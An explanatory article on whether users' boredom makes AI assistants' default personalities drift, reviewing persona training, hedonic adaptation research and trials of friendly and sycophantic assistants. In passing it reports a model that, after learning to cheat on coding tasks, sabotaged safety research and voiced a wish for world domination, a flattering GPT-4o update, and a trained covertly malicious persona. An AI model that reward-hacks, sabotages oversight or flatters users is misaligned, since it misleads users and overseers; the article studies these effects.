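# Does users' appetite for novelty make AI assistants' personalities drift?

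## What is an assistant's default personality, and what would make it drift?

The default personality of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is the tone, manner and traits it shows when the user has not asked for others. It includes how long the assistant's answers are, how readily it jokes or praises, and whether it uses emojis. Companies change these habits with almost every release. One proposed explanation is that users tire of a personality they once liked, the company sees this in its data and changes the personality, and users eventually tire of the new one too.

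ChatGPT is a useful example of an assistant with a persona because users can change it. OpenAI's help page defines a personality as the style and tone of ChatGPT's replies, and it offers presets (ready-made personalities) with names such as Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. The presets don't change the model's abilities or safety rules. In OpenAI's sample answers to the question of whether ants farm fungi, every personality says yes. The default calls the ants "basically tiny mushroom farmers" and explains how they do it. Efficient answers in four sentences. Cynical covers the same biology and adds that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. OpenAI describes the default as "clear and neutral", but it can be playful. In another sample, it answers a request for a space game with a rocket emoji and the promise of a "space romp".

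Every assistant has a default personality, since every reply has some tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the assistant should by default sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend".

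An assistant's default persona is its usual manner. For example, an assistant that answers "Hello" with "Hello! How can I assist you today?" rather than "Yo! What's up?" has a professional persona. Its intended character is the set of values and dispositions that the company says it should have, such as telling users the truth when they would rather hear something else.

People disagree about which traits are style and which are character. OpenAI dropped most of the Model Spec's style rules in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Kindness, curiosity and love of humanity also disappeared or became less prominent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), arguing that these traits were never style.

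### How a company sets a persona

A language model starts with no single persona. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next words in a very large body of text, which features real people and fictional characters of every kind. Anthropic argues in *The persona selection model* that this teaches the model to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. The company can shape that character at several points.

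One influence on an assistant's default personality is the set of example responses used in training. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it first trains a model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. If the examples tend to open with a compliment, the model's replies will too.

Reward signals can also shift an assistant's personality. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI lists some of the questions behind the scores, including whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the list. In an invented example with only two signals, a plain reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and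 0.5 for how much users like it, while a warmer and looser reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. If accuracy has 90% of the weight, the plain reply scores higher overall, by 0.86 to 0.81. If accuracy has 70%, the warm reply scores higher, by 0.83 to 0.78. An assistant can therefore become warmer without anyone deciding that it should, because somebody added a signal or increased its weight for another reason.

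Anthropic has also used a more direct method, described in *Claude's Character* (2024). Researchers write a list of traits. Claude invents messages relevant to a trait, writes several replies in keeping with the traits, and ranks those replies by how well they fit. Anthropic then trains a preference model (a model that learns to score replies) on the rankings. Users don't rate any of the replies, although researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Users' boredom could therefore influence this training only through the researchers' choice of traits.

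Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of such training in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small open models 11 different personas, from humorous to malevolent, starting each persona from about ten sentences written in the first person. To measure the result, they told a model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, had a second model judge which it had picked, and used 25,000 such judgments to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. Training that started from about ten sentences was thus enough to pull rather different models towards much the same persona, which suggests that a company could keep a persona fairly stable across releases if it wanted to. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, so we can only guess how well this carries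 over to commercial assistants.

A company can change the system prompt, the text it places before every conversation, more quickly than anything in training, because a new version takes effect without retraining. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026), the company tells the model to use a warm tone, keep answers brief, leave out emojis unless the user has asked for them or just used one, and avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "actually". The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a history of these prompts, compared those of two successive models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026). He found that Anthropic had added a similar ban, which he read as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style. A year earlier, in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), he had remarked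 that one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do until told to stop. Outsiders can follow these corrections only in part, because Anthropic does not publish every part of its prompts.

The last step is deciding whether to release the model. In 2025, OpenAI described running automated evaluations of each candidate model, having experienced staff hold long conversations with it (which OpenAI calls "vibe checks"), and then running a small A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. The test measures thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. People then decide based on all these results, and they are sometimes wrong. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users. GPT-4o had five major updates focused on personality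 and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name.

Users' reactions can therefore change an assistant's persona in at least three ways: developers can use them as a reward signal in training, use them to choose between versions in an A/B test, or respond to complaints by adding a line to the system prompt. This does not establish whether users' boredom changes the persona in any of these ways.

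### Four patterns that look alike

Persona drift here means change in the default persona from one release to the next. Some researchers use the phrase for an assistant that slides out of character during a long conversation, which is a different problem. Drift can take several shapes, with different causes. The table shows one trait, warmth on a scale from 0 to 10, across six imaginary releases, and what to expect of the seventh.

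| Pattern | Warmth, releases 1 to 6 | Release 7 | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 | A pressure that always pushes the same way, such as a reward signal that favours warm replies |
| Cycle | 5, 7, 5, 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A pressure away from whatever users have had lately |
| Correction that overshoots | 5, 9, 3, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | A fixed target, a mistake, and a repair that goes too far |
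| Random wandering | 5, 6, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3 or 5 | Side effects of unrelated changes |

These four patterns would be hard to tell apart after only the first three releases, because the trend and the wandering persona have both risen by one point twice, and the cycle and the correction have both risen and fallen again.

Six releases are better, but not by much. Suppose a persona's warmth starts at 5 and moves one point up or down at each later release, depending on a coin toss. The five tosses can fall in 32 ways. In 8 of them, warmth changes direction exactly once. In 20 of them, it returns to 5 at some point, so a persona that drifts purely by chance has a five-in-eight chance of revisiting its starting point within six releases. A persona cycle is drift that returns towards an earlier style after moving away from it. One such return is therefore weak evidence that anything other than chance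 is causing the cycle.

Accidents of this sort are plausible. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour at odds with the Model Spec. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that the model infers what sort of character would cheat and takes on that character's other traits. A side effect on warmth would be much milder and easier to miss.

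The overshooting correction is the easiest to recognise given enough releases, because its swings shrink while those of a cycle stay the same size. Timing also helps, since a company can repair a mistake within days, but a change caused by boredom should come only after users have had time to get used to the old persona. This is an inference from the meaning of "boredom", which requires repeated contact. Nobody has yet measured how long users take to get bored with an assistant.

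Measuring only warmth also oversimplifies the problem. A persona can regain its old warmth but remain terser and more sardonic than it was, so whether it counts as having returned to its default depends on which traits someone measures.

### The hypothesis in five premises

The boredom hypothesis is really five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. **Users tire of a persona.** Their liking for an unchanged persona falls with use, and it falls because of the repetition. People who disliked it from the first day do not count, and neither do people whose needs have changed.
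2. **They then prefer a different persona to the one they know.** This does not follow from the first premise. Someone can be tired of a familiar manner and still choose it over a strange one.
3. **The signals that companies read register this preference.** A thumbs-down does not come with a reason, and a bored user may click nothing at all. If boredom leaves no mark on ratings, comparisons or usage, a company that goes by its data has nothing to respond to.
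4. **Companies respond by changing the default, in a way that returns or wanders.** A company that answered every sign of fatigue with more warmth would produce a trend. One that answered with presets might leave the default where it was.
5. **The changes reach intended character and not only manner.** For example, users tire of a gentle assistant, the company trains a blunter one, and the new model turns out to care less about the people it talks to.

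The fifth premise is the one that would make the matter serious, and the companies' own accounts give some reason to consider it. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. They also acknowledge that a commercial incentive might affect which traits Anthropic brings out. Maiya and colleagues used the same procedure to train a poetic persona and a persona that hides malice in helpful-looking advice, so the same tools can set both manner and values. None of this shows that a change of tone, made to please bored users, has ever altered an assistant's values.

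The hypothesis fails if any of its five premises fails. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. If only the last premise failed, boredom could still explain why assistants' manner swings. If the third failed, many users could be bored while companies changed their assistants for other reasons. No study has tested all five premises together, and much of the research relevant to the first two is about things other than AI assistants.

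## When do people tire of things they enjoy?

The boredom hypothesis rests on the claim that people like an unchanged thing less the more they use it. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued that people get used to improvements in their lives and have to keep gaining just to stay as happy as they were. They called this the hedonic treadmill. In 1978 Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman tested the idea by interviewing 22 lottery winners (with prizes from $50,000 to $1 million), 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. The winners rated their happiness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, barely above the comparison group's 3.8, and took less pleasure than that group in ordinary events such as eating breakfast.

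The study is famous, but it is weak evidence. If ratings varied by about a point from person to person, results from groups of 22 would be consistent with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.8 points. The researchers also interviewed people only after the event, so they never saw anyone's happiness rise and fall back. The accident victims averaged 2.96, which is above the middle of the scale but almost a point below the comparison group. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) note in *Hedonic Adaptation* that many readers have taken this score as a sign of remarkable adaptation. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald (2007) followed British lottery players and found that winners of medium-sized prizes still had better mental health two years later.

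Hedonic adaptation occurs when something stays the same but gives less pleasure or displeasure over time. Frederick and Loewenstein's review suggests it is common but far from universal. In one study of 900 cosmetic surgery patients, the share who were satisfied rose from 70% after three months to 85% after four years, although patients may feel some pressure to say the operation was worth it.

Lottery wins and surgery are also rather distant from this question, since someone can get sick of a song while being as happy with life as ever. Experiments that repeat one small pleasure and track how much people enjoy it are more useful.

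### The adaptation-level model

The simplest model of adaptation goes back to the psychologist Harry Helson, who proposed that people judge each experience against the level that feels neutral to them, called the adaptation level. Frederick and Loewenstein set out a version in which recent experiences count for more than old ones. A person's enjoyment is *x* − *A*, where *x* is how good the experience is and *A* is the adaptation level. After each exposure, *A* moves a fixed fraction of the way towards *x*.

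Suppose someone used to office coffee of quality 4 starts going to a café where the coffee has quality 8, and that *A* moves half the remaining distance to 8 with each cup.

| Cup | Quality (*x*) | Adaptation level (*A*) | Enjoyment (*x* − *A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.75 | 0.25 |

Each cup gives half as much enjoyment as the one before, although the coffee has not changed. After the fifth cup, *A* is about 7.9, so office coffee, which felt neutral a week earlier, would feel like −3.9. If *A* closed only a fifth of the gap each time, the fifth cup would still give an enjoyment of 1.6.

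Adaptation explains why pleasure fades, but not why anyone would want something different. Someone who has adapted to coffee of quality 8 would enjoy quality 9 and dislike quality 7. If an assistant's warmth worked like this, users who had got used to a warm persona would want a warmer one, producing a steady trend toward more warmth. A cycle would require them to tire of the warmth itself.

The model also doesn't account for the many experiences that are pleasant without being better than usual. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the equation. With a constant of 3, the five cups would give 7, 5, 4, 3.5 and 3.25, so the coffee would become ordinary but never unpleasant. Some experiences also stay in people's minds for much longer than a weighted average would allow. Frederick and Loewenstein cite the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution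 and apparently felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing everything with what they had once owned.

Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish a shift in adaptation level, in which a situation comes to feel normal, from desensitisation, in which a person reacts less to all situations of that kind. Their example is a prisoner in a seven-foot cell, who is so miserable on his first day that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Once his adaptation level has shifted, the small cell feels normal and two extra feet seem worth having. If he has instead become desensitised, he minds his cell less but doesn't care about a bigger one either. People who have adapted in the first way may be picky about small changes, while desensitised people typically have little motivation to change anything. Both would report less pleasure than they did at first, so we can't tell from a fall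 in ratings which of them wants a change.

### Adaptation, satiation and boredom

Researchers often use the terms for declining enjoyment loosely, so Galak and Redden (2018), in their review *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, use "hedonic decline" for every case in which repeated exposure reduces enjoyment. They sort the causes into feedback from the body, changes in perception, and people's reflections on what they have consumed.

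Satiation is a drop in enjoyment caused by repeated consumption, and the enjoyment recovers after a break. The adaptation-level model does not include this recovery. If *A* moves only when the person drinks coffee, it stays at 7.9 during a week without coffee. The next café coffee is then as unexciting as the last, whereas a satiated person would enjoy it again.

Boredom is the feeling that something is failing to hold one's attention. People can be bored by something the first time they encounter it, and they can come to enjoy a daily coffee less without being bored by it. In *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive?*, Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025) tried to distinguish boredom from the weakening of feelings with repetition by showing people the same images ten times each. They asked participants how each image made them feel, and also how interested and engaged they were,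 in case their feelings weakened only because they lost interest in the task. Interest did drop, from 4.1 out of 7 before the task to an average of 2.5 during it.

How long satiation lasts varies widely. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, describes an experiment in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks and showed no satiation, presumably because a week was long enough to recover. In another experiment, people heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times and had hardly recovered three weeks later. But those asked to recall other musicians they had heard in the meantime enjoyed the song as much as ever.

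The song experiment and others in Redden's chapter suggest that satiation depends partly on what people remember. People with amnesia satiate less on food, and people who count their swallows satiate faster. In another experiment, researchers showed participants a photograph of a beach for five minutes, then asked how often they had seen it, using a scale altered to make some of them feel they had seen it unusually often. Those participants enjoyed it less the next time, although they had seen it no more than anyone else. *Collective Satiation* (Bhargave, Montgomery and Redden, 2017) found that enjoyment declines faster when people share an experience.

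People usually tire most of whatever feature they are paying attention to. With food this is often the flavour, and people who have had enough of one food also tire of others that taste similar. If the same applies to how somebody talks, people should tire of a conspicuous catchphrase before they tire of general friendliness, but this is a guess from experiments mostly about food.

People also differ in how their enjoyment declines. *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* distinguishes people whose enjoyment stays flat, people whose enjoyment declines steadily, and people whose enjoyment drops early. Averages can hide these differences. If half of a group never tires of something and the other half loses four points of enjoyment, the average falls by two points, even though no one's enjoyment fell by two points.

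Sorting people by their first reaction can also exaggerate how much they tire of something. In *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, participants smelled two odours 20 times each. Those who had rated an odour pleasant at the start liked it less by the end, and they sniffed it less. Some of this decline would have happened even without the repetition, because people who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a more typical one later. Ratings from a product's most enthusiastic early users would tend to fall for the same reason.

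### What slows or reverses the decline

Breaks can restore enjoyment even when people would rather not have them. Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, showed 87 students an episode of the sitcom *Taxi* with or without its original adverts. The students then compared it with another sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5, with positive numbers favouring *Taxi*. The average rating was 0.92 among students who saw the adverts and −0.90 among the rest. Another 74 students, who only read a description, predicted the opposite.

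In a second experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested whether programmes with adverts seem better only by contrast with the adverts. They interrupted a four-minute cartoon with an advert that people liked at least as much as the cartoon, and the interruption still raised ratings from 4.47 to 5.38 out of 7. The benefit disappeared for people who adapt slowly and for videos that people don't tire of much, as expected if the adverts worked by interrupting adaptation.

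Nelson and Meyvis found in 2008 that breaks also made massages and looped fragments of songs more enjoyable. Kupor, Reich and Shiv (2015) recount that breaks make bad experiences worse, too. During a break from an annoying noise, people can lose the tolerance they had built up.

Noticing differences also slows satiation. In a 2008 experiment, Redden gave people the same assortment of jellybeans but labelled them either by flavour, such as cherry or lemon, or just as jellybeans. People who saw the flavour labels satiated more slowly, because they no longer felt they were eating the same thing over and over. He found the same with nature photographs when he sorted them into narrower categories.

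Consuming something familiar in a new way can also make it more enjoyable, but the new way soon becomes familiar too. In *Bored?* (2026), O'Brien describes asking people to eat popcorn with either their fingers or chopsticks. Those using chopsticks enjoyed the popcorn more at first, but this advantage had gone by the second round.

O'Brien has also found that people expect repetition to be duller than it is. His team stopped visitors as they left a genetics exhibit at a Chicago science museum. Some predicted how much they would enjoy going round again straight away, and others went round again. Those who repeated the visit enjoyed it more than the first group had predicted. O'Brien thinks this is because people can easily picture what they have already seen but not what they missed. His 2019 paper *Enjoy It Again* covers seven such studies with 3,356 participants, and people underestimated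 how much they would enjoy repeats even when their enjoyment did fall. So someone who says they would be bored of a thing by next month may be wrong.

People can also make the opposite mistake. *Anticipating Adaptation to Products* (2008) concludes that consumers often fail to foresee that they will get used to what they buy. The two findings are compatible, because shoppers tend not to think about adaptation unless something reminds them how long they will own the product, whereas O'Brien's question about a second visit makes people think about repetition. The wording of a survey could therefore affect how much boredom people report.

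### When repetition increases liking or annoyance

Repetition can also make people like something more. In 1968 Robert Zajonc found that people came to prefer initially neutral things, such as photographs of men's faces, after seeing them repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. This effect and hedonic adaptation can both hold because they often apply to different things or at different times. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Montoya and colleagues found that liking follows an inverted U, rising over the early exposures and then falling. Researchers would therefore see only the rise if they stopped early, and might see only the fall if they began with people's established favourites.

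Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell observed that repetition can make people like a food less or more. People who ate their chosen flavour of ice cream on eight days in a row liked it less over time, but people who ate plain yoghurt every day came to like it more, contrary to their own predictions. The yoghurt was unfamiliar and had more room to improve than the ice cream, which was already a favourite. Enjoyment also depends on the time between servings. Frederick and Loewenstein remark that someone might like kiwi fruit more every year and still not enjoy the fifth one at dinner as much as the first.

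People do not reliably get used to unpleasant things either. Frederick and Loewenstein describe interviews with first-year students whose annoyance at dormitory noise grew over the year. In similar interviews, people living near a new highway were just as irritated after sixteen months as after four, and the share who expected never to adjust had risen from 30% to 52%. Noise may be a special case because it is unpredictable. Prisoners do adapt considerably to prison.

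Yartsev and colleagues directly compared how quickly feelings fade for pleasant and unpleasant images. They showed each of 104 participants the two images that person had found most pleasant and the two most unpleasant, ten times each. On a 30-point scale, the strength of people's feelings fell by about 0.63 points per repetition for the pleasant images and 0.45 for the unpleasant ones. This gap came mainly from anxious people, and the least anxious showed no clear difference. A second study, in which everyone saw the same images, also found that pleasant feelings faded faster. Most of the participants were students, and results from images shown for five seconds may not apply to something people use daily for months.

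Even so, liking could turn into dislike if pleasure fades faster than irritation. Suppose that a radio presenter's jokes add 4 points to a new listener's enjoyment and a verbal tic subtracts 2. If the pleasure of the jokes halves with each programme and the irritation stays the same, the listener's enjoyment falls from 2 to 0, then to −1, −1.5 and −1.75. The presenter has not changed, but the listener now has a reason to want a different one. Getting used to the jokes would not have created that reason without the tic.

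### Why people choose variety

Novelty-seeking means choosing something because it is new or different, apart from its other merits. Variety-seeking is closely related, but the alternative may be familiar. Satiation is a good reason to seek variety. In the standard food experiment, participants rate several foods, eat one of them until they have had enough, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they have eaten than for the others. People also eat over 40% more in a four-course meal when each course is different.

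Variety has a drawback, however, which Redden calls trading down. Someone tired of their favourite restaurant has to go to one they normally like less. This is worthwhile only if they would now enjoy the alternative more than the favourite, and people often switch before that point. In 1999 Rebecca Ratner, Barbara Kahn and Kahneman found that people choosing songs switched for the sake of variety to ones they liked less, and enjoyed them less while listening.

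Redden attributes this partly to people overestimating how tired they will be of a favourite. Suppose a favourite song is worth 8 points on the first play and loses 1 point with each repeat, while the second-best song is worth 6. The listener should play the favourite at least twice. If they expect it to lose 3 points per repeat, they will switch after one play and get 6 points instead of 7. Someone who saw only their choices might think they were bored with the favourite, but they would still have preferred it to the song they switched to.

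Sometimes a small change gives people enough variety. In a study of purchases that Redden cites, shoppers switched between flavours of crisps more than between brands. They seem to have wanted a different flavour, which they could get from the same brand.

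## Do people tire of an assistant's personality?

Most experiments on fading enjoyment use food, music or pictures, but one large trial has used an AI assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had about 2,000 people talk to versions of the same model every weekday for four weeks. People found the friendlier versions more engaging at first, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the end of the month.

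### How the trial varied friendliness

The trial varied relationship-seeking, which is when an assistant acts like a friend. This includes using humour, claiming to have feelings and lived experience, talking about "itself", and showing interest in the user's life.

To make a model friendly, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector rather than an instruction. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to push its replies in a chosen direction. The team trained the vector on about 16,000 AI-written examples, each with a friendly reply and a plain reply to the same message, so that adding it favoured the friendly replies and subtracting it favoured the plain ones. For example, if adding the vector makes a friendly reply three times as likely and the plain alternative half as likely, the odds of the friendly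 reply over the plain one rise sixfold. Training adjusts the vector to raise these odds across all the examples.

The model was Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The software added *λv* to the activations at one of its middle layers, where *v* is the vector and *λ* is the dose. The trial used five doses: −1 (the coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the unmodified model), 0.5 and +1 (the friendliest).

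A steering vector is also harder for users to override than a prompt. The team simulated users who asked the model, halfway through a conversation, to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. Models with a prompted persona shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial therefore couldn't easily change a persona they disliked by asking, as ChatGPT users often can.

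In a pilot with 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the dose, and the replies remained about equally coherent. The model's scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. However, its sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests) rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5 on the team's tests. The friendlier versions in the trial probably also flattered people more, so we can't tell how much of their appeal came from friendliness and how much from flattery.

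For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each person to one dose, with about 400 people per dose. Half the participants talked about their emotions and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policy. Half used a version of the AI that remembered earlier conversations. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Afterwards, people rated the AI on three 100-point scales, from "dislike" to "like", from "boring" to "engaging" and from "unhelpful" to "helpful". Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end of the trial.

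Another 1,506 people took part in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to them, so comparing the groups gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

### The friendly versions lost most of their lead

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions (positive dose) 11 points more engaging than the plain versions (negative dose). By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the plain ones rose by 0.19.

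Over the 19 steps from the first session to the last, the friendly versions lost about 3.2 points and the plain ones gained about 3.6. Slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from people liking the plain versions more, and boredom with friendliness can explain only the rest. The friendly versions' loss was also small on a 100-point scale, and they were still ahead when the trial ended. Kirk and colleagues summarised the change with straight lines, so we can't tell from the slopes whether the decline was levelling off.

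Still, the result is stronger evidence of fading appeal than a drop in ratings from a product's most enthusiastic early users would be, because the study assigned the friendly versions at random. Ratings of the plain versions rose, which is evidence against the possibility that participants had grown tired of the study itself, since that would have lowered everyone's ratings.

People rated the friendly and plain versions as almost equally helpful, and this did not change significantly over the month, so they do not seem to have become disillusioned with the friendly versions' answers. On a scale from tool to friend, they rated the friendly versions about 14 points closer to a friend than the plain ones, and this did not change significantly from week to week. They apparently still noticed the friendliness but enjoyed it less.

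Users were partly bored with the topic. Conversations about personal matters started out 2.6 points more engaging than those about politics, but that lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, which would make them about 1.6 points less engaging by the end. They also came to seem less helpful. Someone who has discussed their sleep and job with an assistant for a month may be tired of those subjects, whatever the assistant's manner. A company that looked only at falling ratings could easily mistake this for boredom with the persona.

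Even at the start, appeal peaked at a dose of 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. (The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a dose of 0.28.) Kirk and colleagues compare this drop in appeal to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They add that too much warmth backfires "especially over longer time horizons". Users could therefore like an assistant less because it is too friendly from the first day or because it stays friendly for a long time, and only the second could be boredom.

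### Tired of friendliness, or used to it?

The trial measured fading appeal, but it offered nobody a different persona, so it didn't test whether people wanted one, as the boredom hypothesis requires. There are at least two explanations for the fading, and they lead to opposite predictions about what users would want next.

One explanation is that people got used to whichever assistant they had. In the adaptation-level model, enjoyment is the difference between an experience and the level that feels neutral. Suppose people are used to an assistant with a warmth of 5 and like more warmth, at least up to 8. Someone given an assistant with a warmth of 8 starts with an enjoyment of 3, and someone given one with a warmth of 2 starts with −3. Once each person's neutral level has moved halfway towards their new assistant, their enjoyment is 1.5 and −1.5. The difference between them has shrunk from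 6 to 3, half because the first person's enjoyment fell and half because the second person's rose, which is roughly the symmetry that Kirk and colleagues found.

The other explanation is that people grew tired of jokes and personal questions, while those with a plain assistant came to like it through familiarity, as in the mere exposure effect. It would be something of a coincidence for these two separate processes to proceed at nearly the same speed, but both are well established, and nothing in the trial rules them out.

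Now suppose a company switches users of the friendly assistant to a plain one. If they have adapted, the plain assistant will feel cold and they will complain. If they are satiated, it may be a relief, and only then would their reactions push the company back towards a plain personality.

A break would help distinguish the two, because satiation wears off. If users of a friendly version took a month off from all assistants and then enjoyed that version as much as on the first day, that would suggest satiation. The trial did not include such a break.

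The study also differed from ordinary use in ways that could make boredom more or less likely. Participants were paid to come back, so bored ones had a reason to stay. They spoke to the AI about set topics for a few minutes a day, whereas someone who uses an assistant for work may see its habits for hours. And most people who use an assistant for a spreadsheet aren't looking for company, so they may never have enjoyed its manner enough for that enjoyment to fall far.

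### Liking it less and missing it more

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something without liking it, as in some addictions. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Users of the friendly versions agreed more, by an average of 6 points out of 100. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all levels of friendliness and somewhat faster at the higher levels, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

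The researchers estimated whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month, to see whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals.

| | Sadness rising | Sadness falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking falling** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues worry most about the 23% who liked the AI less over time but were sadder each week to stop, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. About one more person fell into this group for every 23 given a friendly version of the AI rather than a plain one. However, the grouping uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a fraction of a point counts the same as someone who came to find the AI tedious. Some of the sadness may also have been about the month-long study ending rather than about losing the AI.

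Across all doses combined, from the coldest to the friendliest, the table shows that liking rose for 59% of people and fell for 41%. A company with a similar mix of users would therefore have more people growing fonder of its assistant than growing less fond of it. More than half of the people whose liking fell also became sadder to stop using the assistant. Such users might well keep opening the app every day, so anyone who looked only at usage would miss that they were enjoying it less.

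Other measures also suggested attachment. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once, for the same pay. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the single-session group. A month with a friendly version also made people about 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, while a single session had no clear effect.

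People did not seem to get much in return. The friendly versions improved their mood more after each conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month, and there was no detectable gain in emotional or social health. Friendships between people also lose their early excitement, but they usually deepen as friends come to understand each other. In the trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the friendlier versions.

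### Flattery may last longer

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied sycophancy separately from friendliness by giving three versions of GPT-4o the same instructions on tone. One version affirmed the user's views, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Their longest study had 1,364 American participants. Those given an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group had no AI. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship, because flattery is most likely to matter in these cases.

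The appeal of flattery did not fade much. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. Other ratings, such as how good people felt after a conversation, stayed flat or fell slightly.

This is hard to reconcile with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which people felt less understood over time. Sycophancy alone can't explain the difference, because users of the neutral version also felt slightly more understood over the weeks. The topic may matter, since everyone in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues asked for advice about their own life, while half of the participants in the other trial argued about policy. If both results are correct, people may tire of an assistant that jokes and professes feelings sooner than they tire of one that agrees with them. A company that cut the jokes because users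 were losing interest could then make its assistant plainer but no less sycophantic.

Participants who used the sycophantic AI did not tire of it, but they became less satisfied with their social lives, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral version. They still spent just as much time with other people. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the fall in satisfaction was associated with a narrowing gap between how well participants felt the AI understood them and how well other people did. They suggest that easy understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. This resembles a shift in adaptation level, and it might also make a more candid assistant feel disappointing, though no participant switched versions.

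In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and asked which one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

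But each of these conversations lasted only three turns, so the study shows what people prefer within minutes. The friendly versions in the four-week trial also had their largest lead that early. After three months, someone who picked the sycophantic version might still prefer it, or might find its praise worthless because it praises everything.

### Earlier chatbots and an invented photo company

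Researchers saw enthusiasm for a chatbot fade well before modern assistants existed. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people, mostly students, chat seven times over three weeks with Mitsuku, which had four times won a prize for the world's best social chatbot. They told van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, that people were impressed at first but grew less enthusiastic with each conversation. Mitsuku began to repeat itself, retained little from earlier chats and sometimes gave replies that made no sense.

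Those are mostly faults of ability, and people might have lost interest in Mitsuku under any persona. Better technology has removed some of them, but some improvements help less than expected. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a version with a working memory. Those participants clearly noticed the memory, but it made no difference to how engaging or likeable they found the AI.

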